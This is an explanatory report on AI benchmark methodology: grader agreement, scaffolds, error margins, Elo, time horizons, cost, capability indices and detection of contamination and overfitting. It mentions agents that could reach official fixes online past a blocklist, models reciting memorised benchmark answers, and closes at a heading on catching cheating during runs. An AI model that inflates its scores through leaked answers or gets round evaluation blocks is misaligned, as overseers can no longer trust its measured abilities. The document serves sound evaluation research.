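Human graders are an imperfect standard too, because they often disagree with one another. Graders for the Remote Labor Index also compared pairs of AI deliverables, and Mazeika and colleagues report that the graders gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three options. Most of the disagreements were mild, as graders chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. Each comparison took 17.4 minutes on average, longer than an acceptance decision.

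Majority votes and large numbers of tasks reduce the effect of graders' mistakes if those mistakes are independent. An AI judge that overlooks fake renders will overlook them on every project, so running it more often won't help. Human graders can also share a weakness, most likely paying too much attention to appearance. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about what evaluators do to get experts to judge work as paying customers would, rather than by superficial features.

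An experiment on GDPval suggests that appearance matters to experts. GPT-5 lost comparisons mainly because of formatting errors, and over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted it to check its work rigorously, look at its pages as images, and avoid odd characters and wordiness. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate with experts rose by five points. Some of the gain may have come from more accurate content. Clients also have good reason to reject a report full of black squares, so the experts weren't necessarily biased, though they would be if a tidy layout led them to miss a wrong total.

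Evaluators could save time by having an AI judge grade the work first and people check only its passes. For Opus 4.8, three people would have needed about 26 hours to regrade the judge's 45 passes, compared with 137 hours for all 240 projects. People would also have to grade a random sample of the rejected work, in case the judge had failed something good. The saving will shrink as agents improve, because the judge will pass more work for people to check.

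## Comparing scores across models, budgets and dates

Two scores may not be comparable even when the same people grade every deliverable. One agent may have had better tools or a larger budget, or the difference between the scores may be small enough to be due to chance.

### What has to stay the same

To find out whether one model is better than another, an evaluator has to hold constant everything else that affects the score, including the tasks, scaffold, prompt, limits on money and time, number of attempts and grading standard. Tests reported under the same benchmark name often differ in several of these.

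Epoch AI found in 2025 that changing the scaffold alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in open-source software. Digital Applied (2026) puts the top score in June at 95.0%, so the strongest models now have less room for such swings on this benchmark, though they still have plenty on harder ones.

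Scores also depend on how the evaluator connects to the model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test in which the agent deals with a simulated customer, depending on which programming interface the evaluator used. Outside companies that host open-weight models also introduce faults. In Epoch's tests, some returned empty or shortened answers. One never received the setting for reasoning effort, so OpenAI's open-weight model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch found that hosts served newer models worse than established ones, which is a problem because evaluators want to test new models as soon as possible.

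Some differences in how a test is run have little effect on scores. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures (a setting for how random the output is) on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The same model scored between 74% and 80%, but scores varied about that much even when the settings stayed the same. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a published score of 65% on this test, while Epoch measured 55% on average over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings, but couldn't tell which ones, because evaluators often don't publish them.

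Evaluators also have to decide how to treat tasks the model never finished. OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks because of technical problems. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score 66.8% if the other 23 counted as failures.

Scores also depend on how evaluators handle refusals. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request, an evaluator could count a failure or have the older Claude Opus 4.8 try instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators made different choices, and that Opus 4.8 took over on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index. Counting all of those tasks as failures could lower the score by as much as eight points. Using Opus 4.8 gives customers a better idea of what the product can do, but part of the score then comes from another model.

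### One scaffold or each model's best

An evaluator can run every model in one common scaffold or run each in the scaffold that suits it best. Suppose model A completes 30% of tasks in a common scaffold and 45% in its developer's own, while model B completes 34% and 38%. B scores higher in the common scaffold and A scores higher in the developers' own, and both results are correct.

A common scaffold removes one explanation for the gap. If B beats A with the same tools and instructions, the reason can't be that B's developer wrote a better scaffold. Other researchers can also repeat the test more easily, because a simple open-source scaffold changes less often than a commercial product. But a common scaffold isn't neutral. A model trained to edit files with one kind of tool will perform worse in a scaffold that offers a different kind.

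Running each model in its best scaffold shows more of what it can do. The Center for AI Safety did this for the Remote Labor Index in July 2026, with only small changes to each scaffold, because it wanted a set-up close to what people use for real work. That suits a benchmark about automating freelance projects, since a client would buy the model and scaffold together. The drawback is that a rise in the score may come from the model, the scaffold or both.

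Running both models in both scaffolds would separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, but each extra combination adds about 137 hours of human grading on the Remote Labor Index. The original evaluators tried some models in two set-ups. Scale Labs lists only the better result for each agent, so GPT-5's entry is its command-line result, which was higher than its desktop result. Taking the better of two results gives an agent a slight advantage over one tested only once.

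### Margins of error on 240 projects

If an agent completes a share *p* of *n* projects, the standard error of its score is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that. The margin shows how much the score might move if the evaluators repeated the test with other projects of the same kind.

Remote Labor Index scores are almost certainly based on 240 projects, although Scale Labs says they are based on 230 private projects. Allowing for rounding, all 15 automation rates on its July leaderboard match a whole number of projects out of 240, and none matches a whole number out of 230.

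| Agent, November 2026 | Projects out of 240 | Automation rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% | ± 6.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3% | ± 5.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 20.8% | ± 5.1 points |

Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 48 projects, or 20 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 4.1 points, so the true lead is probably between 12 and 28 points. Two equally able agents would differ by this much only about twice in a million tests. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by a single project. Two equally able agents scoring around 21% would differ by at least one project in more than 95% of tests, so this lead is no evidence that Opus 5.5 is better.

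These margins don't include differences in how the evaluators ran the agents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* labels the 41.3% "High effort" but doesn't label the other scores in that row, so the other agents may have run at a higher or lower setting. Luck is a very poor explanation for Fable 5.2's lead, but unequal conditions could explain some of it.

The simple formula for the margin of error is inaccurate for scores near zero. Manus originally completed 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5%, and better methods give a range of roughly 1% to 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in last place, completed two. If two equally able agents had eight successes between them, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 29% of the time, so the order of the first ranking was largely unreliable. Scale Labs publishes no margin of error for any automation rate, so readers have to calculate it themselves.

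Evaluators also report error margins differently. Epoch usually shows one standard error on each side of a score, which is about half as wide as a 95% margin. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and averages the results, which narrows the margin by reducing the effect of luck in individual answers. But the test has only 198 questions, and a model that happens to be strong on those topics will score well on every run.

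### Comparing results project by project

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 attempted the same projects, but the calculation for them treats their results as if each agent had attempted a separate set. Projects that are easy for both agents or hard for both don't help to show which agent is better. A *paired test* removes this shared difficulty by using only the projects that one agent completed and the other failed.

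Project-by-project results can give strong evidence that one agent is better even when the total scores don't. Suppose agent A completes 51 projects (21.3%) and agent B completes 39 (16.3%). If we treat these as separate samples, two equally able agents would differ by at least this much about 16% of the time. But suppose both agents completed the same 36 projects, A alone completed another 15, and B alone completed another 3. If the agents were equally able, each of the 18 projects that only one agent completed would be equally likely to be A's or B's, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would happen less than 1% of the time.

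Pairing helps most when the agents tend to succeed on the same projects. If A and B had completed mostly different projects, the split might have been 43 to 31, which is weak evidence. Pairing also can't turn a one-project lead into strong evidence. Whether Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra disagreed on one project or on 61, the split would be about as even as possible.

To run this test, an outsider needs each agent's result on each project, but the leaderboard shows only totals. Evaluators could publish a table of passes and failures, identifying projects only by number, without revealing the private briefs.

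### Elo ratings

When nearly every agent fails nearly every project, even a paired test has little to work with. Pairwise comparisons get round this, because a grader can usually tell which of two failures is closer to usable. *Elo ratings* turn the outcomes into a scale. If A has rating *R*ₐ and B has rating *R*ᵦ, the chance that a grader prefers A's work is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ) / 400))

If A is rated 100 points above B, the predicted probability that A is preferred to B is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. A program searches for the ratings that best fit all the recorded preferences.

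Suppose two agents both fail all 240 projects, but graders prefer the first agent's attempts 75% of the time. Both have an automation rate of zero, but their Elo ratings differ by 191 points. The Remote Labor Index could therefore use Elo ratings to show steady progress from model to model in 2025, when automation rates ranged from about 1% to 3%.

The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to every agent would change nothing. Scale Labs sets the scale by giving the human professionals 1,000 points. An agent's rating then indicates how often graders would prefer its work to a professional's, but not how often a client would accept it. An agent with 700 points might produce some good work and some bad, or work that always falls slightly short.

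Small Elo gaps look more impressive than they are. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) describes a November 2026 ranking of interactive 3D scenes in which Fable 5.2 was 67 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5, meaning graders would prefer its scene about 60% of the time. The lead is probably real, because the 95% ranges, 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable 5.2 and 1,176 to 1,232 for Sonnet 5.5, don't overlap. Opus 5.5 was two points behind Sonnet 5.5, which is effectively a tie.

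Elo and rubric scores can also rank the same models differently. On AA-Briefcase, the test of long business projects, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored higher than Opus 5.5 on the rubric (66.1% to 61.2%) but lower on Elo (1785 to 1800). The 15-point Elo gap means that judges would choose Opus 5.5's work 52% of the time, so the two models are nearly level on overall preference even though Fable 5.2 meets more of the listed requirements.

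### Time horizons and why they don't fit freelance work

*Time-horizon analysis* describes a model by the length of task it can complete. The research organisation METR made the method well known in 2025, mainly with software tasks. Evaluators record how long each task takes a skilled person, then fit a curve in which the agent's chance of success falls as that time rises. One way to write the curve is

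chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how steeply success falls. The *time horizon* *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With a horizon of four hours and *b* equal to 1, the agent would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

The result is easy to understand and puts very different models on one scale. It also stays useful when a model solves almost every task in an old benchmark, as long as evaluators can add longer tasks. But it only works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

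In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by the hours freelancers had reported spending on them, then compared the agents' success rates across the groups. The rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer, so the Center decided not to report time horizons.

The time-horizon formula is useless when success barely changes with task length. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours. If *b* is 0.1, meaning success falls very slowly with length, a curve through that point gives Fable 5 a time horizon of about two milliseconds. If success rises with length, *b* is negative and the horizon becomes the length of the shortest task on which the agent succeeds at least half the time.

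According to the Center, many things besides length decide whether an agent succeeds. The agents could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, though these tasks may take a professional little time. They could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Across such different trades, task length mostly reflects how slow the work is for people rather than how hard it is for agents.

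The result rules out a steep decline more clearly than a gentle one. Fable 5 had 38 successes, so if the projects were split into four equal groups, each group would average fewer than ten successes, and the margin of error on its success rate would be about nine points either way. Length might also matter within a trade. A ten-minute animation could well be harder for an agent than a one-minute one, even if both are harder than a week of data analysis. The Center accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI in some fields, such as coding, and expects that the pattern on freelance work may change as models improve. For now, a horizon measured on software tasks is a poor predictor of which freelance projects an agent can finish.

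### Cost as part of the score

Two agents with the same score can cost very different amounts. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, with 63 runs per model.

| Model | Runs solved | Cost of all 63 runs | Cost per solved run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 | $75 | $1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | $120 | $2.07 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | $146 | $2.56 |

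The success rates are almost identical, but Fable 5.1 cost about half as much as the model it replaced. A ranking by score alone would not show this improvement.

When success rates differ, the cost per accepted deliverable is more useful than the cost per attempt. If an attempt costs *c*, checking it costs *r* and the agent succeeds with probability *p*, each accepted deliverable costs

(*c* + *r*) / *p*

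on average. Take the November success rates of Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and suppose that an attempt costs $100 with Fable 5.2 and $40 with Opus 5.5. If checking is free, Opus 5.5 is cheaper, at $188 per accepted project against $242. If somebody has to spend $50 of their time checking each attempt, Fable 5.2 becomes cheaper, at $364 against $424. Both costs per attempt are invented, but the more a buyer has to spend on checking, the more a high success rate is worth.

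The cost of an attempt is hard to measure because it depends on how much of the input is *cached*, meaning that the provider has stored the text from an earlier step. Artificial Analysis reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* that Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 and took 44.1 minutes per task on the firm's index, against a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models. The cost calculation uses separate prices for new input, cached input and output. Agents repeatedly send the same growing record back to the model, so caching can largely determine the cost. Fable 5.2 processed 28.3 billion input tokens on the index, which would cost about $226,000 at the full price of $8 per million, or about $4,500 if all of it received the 98% discount for cached text. The real cost is between the two and depends on how well the scaffold uses the cache.

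eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* describes two outside comparisons that reached contradictory conclusions about the two models' costs. eWeek attributes this to differences in prompts, reasoning effort, caching and scaffolds, and concludes that a model can only be cheaper for a particular job. That is a good reason to publish cost beside each score instead of relying on a general price list.

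Prices also complicate comparisons between dates. Anthropic charges less per token for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, so a fixed budget of $150 buys more tokens, and part of any rise in the score may come from the price cut. That part is real progress for a client with $150 to spend, but a researcher studying the model's ability would treat it as a change in test conditions. A token limit would remove the effect of the price change, but it would favour models that use fewer tokens. Running each agent at several budgets and publishing the score at each one would serve both clients and researchers.

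### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark covers every model from every year, since old tests become too easy and new ones are released after old models have gone out of use. Averaging scores requires every model to take the same tests. Artificial Analysis' index is a weighted average of nine evaluations, so scores from before and after the firm changes the list are hard to compare.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* instead estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

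1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and *s* is 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50% on it, and a model with 170 should score 88%. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 170, the same models should score 12% and 50%. Epoch fits all the values at once, so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that share no benchmarks can still be compared, provided other models link their tests.

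As with Elo, the zero point is arbitrary. Epoch originally set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the trend for earlier reasoning models. Hinchcliffe gives about 169 for GPT-6 Astra and notes that the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap. A difference can still be meaningful when the ranges overlap, because the margin on the difference is smaller than the sum of the two margins. If two independent scores each have a margin of four points, the margin on the difference is about 5.7 points, not eight.

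The index summarizes a model's ability across all the benchmarks in one number, which works only if models that do well on some tests also tend to do well on others. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are a few points apart on the index, yet Fable 5.2 reportedly completed almost twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index. Either freelance work depends on skills that the index barely measures, or the two agents ran under different conditions. The index also can't show whether a model is good enough for a job, since even its top two models fell short of Epoch's standard for employees in Hong's test.

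## Detecting contamination and overfitting

Even under identical test conditions, an agent can come first because its model saw the tasks during training, or because its developer tuned it on very similar ones. How an evaluator can check for this depends on what they have access to. A developer can search its own training data. Anyone who can read a model's probabilities can measure how predictable a text is to that model. Most outside evaluators see only the model's answers and have to infer contamination or overfitting from those.

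### Searching the training data

A program can split each task into short overlapping runs of words, called *n-grams*, and search the training data for them. In the lighting example, a document that contains 13 consecutive words of the school's email is probably a copy of it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) note in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that developers commonly remove documents that overlap too much with a benchmark.

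A search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations. Developers can catch these by comparing *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, but this can also flag documents that only share a topic with a test task, such as lighting quotes. A text search is little use when the deliverable is a floor plan or a video. Outsiders can rarely run either check because few developers publish their training data.

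Finding a copy of a test problem in a model's training data doesn't prove that it raised the model's score. The developers of Llemma, a family of mathematics models, published their training data and found a very small number of problems in it from GSM8k, a public test of school arithmetic. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models new problems of the same kind, the models did about as well as on the old ones.

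Benchmark authors can put a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, in every file so that developers can find and delete any document containing it from their training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends filtering strictly for these strings and protecting published tasks with a password. Filtering doesn't work if a developer ignores the string, or if someone copies task material into a blog post without it. An outsider can also ask a model to recite the string. A model that can has probably trained on a page containing it, but that page may have been an article about the benchmark rather than the tasks.

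### Measuring how familiar a text is

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It usually assigns higher probabilities to text from its training data, so an unusually high average suggests that the model has seen the text before. Zhang and colleagues calculated

(1 / *c*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁)

where *c* is the number of characters and *p* is the probability of each token given the ones before it. Dividing by characters allows a comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. For a problem with 100 characters and 25 tokens, a model that gives every token a 50% probability gets −0.17. A model that gives every token 90% gets −0.03, which is closer to zero and so indicates a more familiar text.

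Zhang and colleagues compared how predictable the old problems were to each model with how far its score fell on new problems. Scores tended to fall further when the old problems were more predictable, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. For example, the old problems were least predictable to Mixtral-8x22b and most predictable to a version of it with extra training to follow instructions, yet the two models overfitted by similar amounts. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B had one of the largest falls, although the old problems were fairly unpredictable to it. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual solution steps, which Zhang and colleagues suspect leaked the reasoning but not the problems themselves.

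A text can also be predictable because it is ordinary. Almost any model would assign a high probability to "please find attached our quote", even if it had never seen the school's email. Comparing the text with a newly written one in the same style reduces this problem. But evaluators need probabilities for text they supply, and many commercial services don't provide them.

### Asking a model to complete the task

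An evaluator who sees only outputs can test for contamination by showing a model part of a task and asking for the rest. If a model gets only the first line of the school's email, without the price list, and still gives the correct total of £7,947, it is very unlikely to have guessed.

In February 2026, OpenAI tested for contamination on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, official fix and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. After each turn, an AI judge rated how much the other model had revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published.

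All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence than others that the model had memorised the task. Gemini 3 Flash received only an ID number and returned details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers, which is hard to explain without memory. GPT-5.2 received most of the task's title and returned the fix, a short condition that a good programmer might partly have guessed. Claude Opus 4.5 recited several lines of code and the comment above them, word for word. But the official fix deleted those lines, so they were already in the software and the agent would have had access to them during the test. Opus 4.5 may have memorised an ordinary copy of the program rather than the task.

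OpenAI published examples rather than a count for each model, so the probe shows that contamination exists but not how much it raises scores. A clean result would also be weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, because the model may refuse to recite text or may have learned something useful from a fix that it can't reproduce.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one task, which involved the web toolkit Django, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a note that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. A programmer with only the description would have had no reason to choose that name.

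Faulty tests were OpenAI's other reason for no longer reporting scores on the benchmark. It found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 hard tasks, and many of these faults were tests that demanded details missing from the task description. Such tests increase the effect of contamination on scores, because a model that has memorized the official fix can supply the missing details. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark.

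Later scores fit this explanation but don't prove it. About 82 tasks are faulty, so an agent that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. Digital Applied put June's top score at 95.0%, which requires solving at least 57 of the 82. The agent may have remembered those fixes, but it may also have guessed common naming habits, or the tasks may have been easier than OpenAI's reviewers thought.

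### A new version of an old test: GSM1k

The GSM1k study of 2024 is a good model for testing overfitting, although its models are now long out of date. The best models at the time scored over 95% on GSM8k, which had been public since 2021. Zhang and colleagues, who worked at Scale AI, had people write a new test that was as similar as possible. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote another that took the same number of steps, without help from a language model. One asks at what price Lee must sell six shares, bought at $40 each, to make $24. (The answer is $44.)

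The writers produced 2,108 problems. Reviewers checked them, and other people solved them without seeing the answers. The researchers discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the writer's, which left 1,419, and a final audit left 1,375. Because models make more mistakes with large numbers, the researchers then removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, which left 1,205.

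A lower score on the new test would mean little if the new problems were harder, so the researchers checked this in three ways:

- People tried to pick out the one new problem from a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems or 4.07 old ones, so the new ones were if anything slightly easier.
- Two language models with training data from before GSM8k did about equally well on both. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since models that old solve very few problems in either test.

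Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families showed this drop at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no difference. Overfitted models could still reason; Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower but still solved over half of the new problems.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the data for its largest model alone. They suggest instead that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. If so, the absence of a gap shows that the score is sound, but the training data may still have been contaminated. A gap doesn't prove contamination either, because a developer could also cause one by collecting similar problems for training, or by choosing which version to release based on its GSM8k score.

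Writing a new test this way takes a lot of work, since only 57% of the problems were kept. Changing the numbers in existing tasks takes less work. If the school orders 90 lights instead of 140, it loses the 10% discount and the correct total becomes £5,715. An agent that had memorised the original steps would probably apply the discount anyway. But changing the numbers doesn't test whether the agent can handle a different kind of order.

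Mercor's extra GDPval-style tasks are a similar test for office work. Claude Opus 5 lost more points than Opus 5.5 when Mercor added them, but a weaker model could easily lose more if the new tasks were harder. Without checks like those for GSM1k, readers can't tell from the scores whether difficulty or overfitting caused the larger drop.

### Tasks from after the training cutoff

Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its *training cutoff*, the date when its training data ends. The model can't have memorised tasks created after that date. The method only works if the cutoff date is reliable and the newer tasks aren't harder.

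OpenAI ran this kind of comparison on GPT-6 Astra because it was concerned the model had seen old software vulnerabilities in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks an agent to turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, but 39.0% on 20 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. With 20 tasks, the margin of error is about 21 points either way, so luck can't explain the 61-point drop. Difficulty might explain much of it. OpenAI warns that some of the new vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, and if six of the 20 were, Astra would have succeeded on about 56% of the others.

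The older GPT-5.6 Sol fell further, from 78.5% to 5.5%. OpenAI attributes the 5.5% to a limit of 300 turns, and reports 11.5% when the model ran into fewer limits. The comparison is therefore a reason not to rely on the perfect score, but it doesn't show how much of that score came from memory.

Epoch AI used a new video game in the same way in October 2026. It had built a benchmark from Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which players assemble a deck of cards. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that within months the best models went from barely beating the game to winning over 90% of runs at the easiest setting. But the game is nearly ten years old, and models have been trained on a lot of text about it, so Epoch also tested them on the sequel, released in 2026.

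At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate doesn't show that Astra plays better without prior knowledge. Mantell and Stewart conclude only that prior knowledge doesn't fully explain the models' scores on the original.

Human results allow a rough correction for difficulty. The best players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and 95% in the sequel, so their odds of winning rise from about 5.7:1 to 19:1, a factor of 3.4. If Astra's odds had risen by the same factor, it would have won about 41% of runs in the sequel. Its actual win rate was six points lower, which could be because it knew less about the new game, but could also be due to luck or an error in the human estimates. Either way, its results show no sign of the collapse expected if it had relied mainly on memorised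 strategy.

For another benchmark, Epoch AI looked for somewhat obscure games that models were unlikely to know from training. Evaluators can use obscure tasks without waiting for a new game to be released, but they have to assume that the training data contains little about those tasks.

### Comparing public and private scores

When a benchmark has both public and private tasks, a higher score on the public ones can be a sign of contamination or overfitting. The gap has to be large enough to rule out luck. Suppose an agent completes 60% of 100 public tasks and 50% of 400 private ones. The standard error of the gap is

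√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 5.5 percentage points

The 10-point gap is therefore about 1.8 standard errors. An agent with no advantage on the public tasks would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. Adding private tasks would barely reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the 100 public ones. With 200 public tasks, the same gap would be 2.3 standard errors.

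The Remote Labor Index has only ten public projects, which is far too few for this test. An agent with a true success rate of 41.3% would complete at least seven of the ten about 7% of the time by luck alone, so an evaluator would need to see eight successes before suspecting contamination. If having seen the public projects raised the agent's success rate on them by 20 percentage points, it would still complete at least eight less than 20% of the time. The evaluators also chose these ten as examples, so they may be easier or harder than the rest.

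SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI's successor to SWE-bench Verified, has enough tasks for a useful comparison. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, it contains 731 public tasks, 276 private tasks from the code of 18 startups, and another 858 that Scale AI holds back for its own analysis. The public tasks come from software with *copyleft* licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Scale Labs hopes that this deters developers from training on the code. OpenAI's questioning method still found some contamination, but the cases were much rarer and milder than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model recited a whole fix.

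The table gives scores on both sets, and the gaps between them in standard errors. The 2025 scores come from Scale Labs. The private score for Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, comes from Morph, which sells AI coding tools. The private score for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a June page on Wombatech.

| Model | Public | Private | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 points | 3.1 |
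| Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, June 2026 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 points | 1.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, September 2026 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 points | 2.9 |

All four gaps are in the same direction, which makes luck a poor explanation. But the private tasks come from different companies' software and may be harder. Scale Labs describes the private set as harder, though it also presents the drop as evidence about how well models generalise. The standard errors are also too small, because success rates vary greatly between codebases and 276 tasks from 18 codebases provide less information than 276 unrelated tasks.

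Comparing the gap between public and private scores across models partly controls for differences in task difficulty, because every model faces the same private tasks. GPT-5's score dropped 3.3 points more than Opus 4.1's, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.8 points, so it is no evidence that GPT-5 was more contaminated.

The 858 held-back tasks would allow a fairer comparison, since they come from the same kind of open-source software as the public ones. A gap between scores on the two sets would suggest overfitting to the published tasks. The comparison would not detect any general advantage from training on open-source code, which would raise both scores. Scale Labs doesn't plan to publish results for the held-back set on its leaderboards, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

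Public and private scores are comparable only if they come from the same set-up. Morph lists a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and a best private score of 51.5% on Scale AI's own leaderboard. The 38-point difference reflects different models and scaffolds as well as different tasks. The set-up alone can change a score by more than any gap in the table. GPT-5's public score on Scale Labs' page is now 41.8%, up from 23.1% in 2025, and according to the page, newer runs allow up to 250 turns instead of 50.

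### Finished work that is already online

Clients and freelancers may publish finished work even when the project brief is private. For example, a shop may put a commissioned animation of its earbuds on a product page, and a designer may add a finished apartment to a portfolio. Brand and Burnham report that some of the deliverables for the Remote Labor Index are available online. The private projects may therefore be contaminated too, and comparing them with the public ones would not reveal this because both sets have the same weakness.

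The evaluators keep a blocklist of the pages they know about, but archives and other sites may hold copies. The Center for AI Safety had the same problem with code. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it describes blocking five GitHub addresses where agents could find the official fixes, and warns that this may not stop more powerful models. A blocklist also can't remove anything a model learned in training.

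Brand and Burnham think the overall effect on the Remote Labor Index is probably small, since the briefs are private and most of the work doesn't depend on specific information from the web. A 3D model or a video is also harder to memorise than a few lines of code. Evaluators could reduce the risk further by searching for each project's deliverable before a new round and retiring the project if they find it.

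Office tasks can also become easier without being leaked. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval tasks assume a date that has since passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model from 2026 may have information about what happened in those months, while the professional who wrote the original answer had only the information available at the time. If hindsight turned all of these tasks from failures into successes, the score would rise by about five points. Removing later web pages from the test environment would not help much, because the model's training data may already cover the events.

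Scores can also fall as a benchmark's tasks age. Over half of GDPval tasks depend on web research, and Brand and Burnham found that links in two of the public tasks no longer worked. Scores from 2025 and 2026 on the same tasks therefore come from slightly different tests.

### Keeping tasks private and replacing them

Keeping tasks private prevents most contamination and overfitting, and is easier than detecting them afterwards. OpenAI recommends having experts write tasks privately and gives GDPval as an example. However, Artificial Analysis and Mercor both test models on the GDPval tasks that OpenAI has published, so their tests lack this protection.

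A private task is no longer fully private once an evaluator tests a commercial model on it, because the brief has to go to the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on tasks sent this way, but held back a few finished problems that they never sent to anyone. If later models did much better on the problems already sent than on those held back, this would suggest a leak. The held-back set has to be large enough to show such a gap, which is also why ten public projects are too few.

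Keeping a benchmark's tasks private makes its mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could question three models about SWE-bench Verified and check its tests because the tasks and fixes were public. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI did the same for SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks and withdrew its recommendation of that benchmark in July 2026 because almost 30% of the tests were faulty. Nobody outside Scale AI can easily check whether the private tasks have the same faults. Readers of the Remote Labor Index can't check the 230 private briefs for missing information or judge for themselves whether a client would have accepted a rejected design.

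Replacing tasks regularly is a compromise, because evaluators can publish the old ones. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Such a promise means that outsiders can eventually check the work, and that the evaluator can't quietly withhold the tasks if they turn out to be poor.

The Remote Labor Index could retire a fifth of its private projects (46) each year. At the original average of $41 per sample, buying enough samples to replace them would cost a few thousand dollars, even if reviewers again rejected more than half. To keep scores comparable, the evaluators would also have to run some older agents on the new projects, which would take about 26 hours of human grading per agent.

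## Reading transcripts to find cheating during a run

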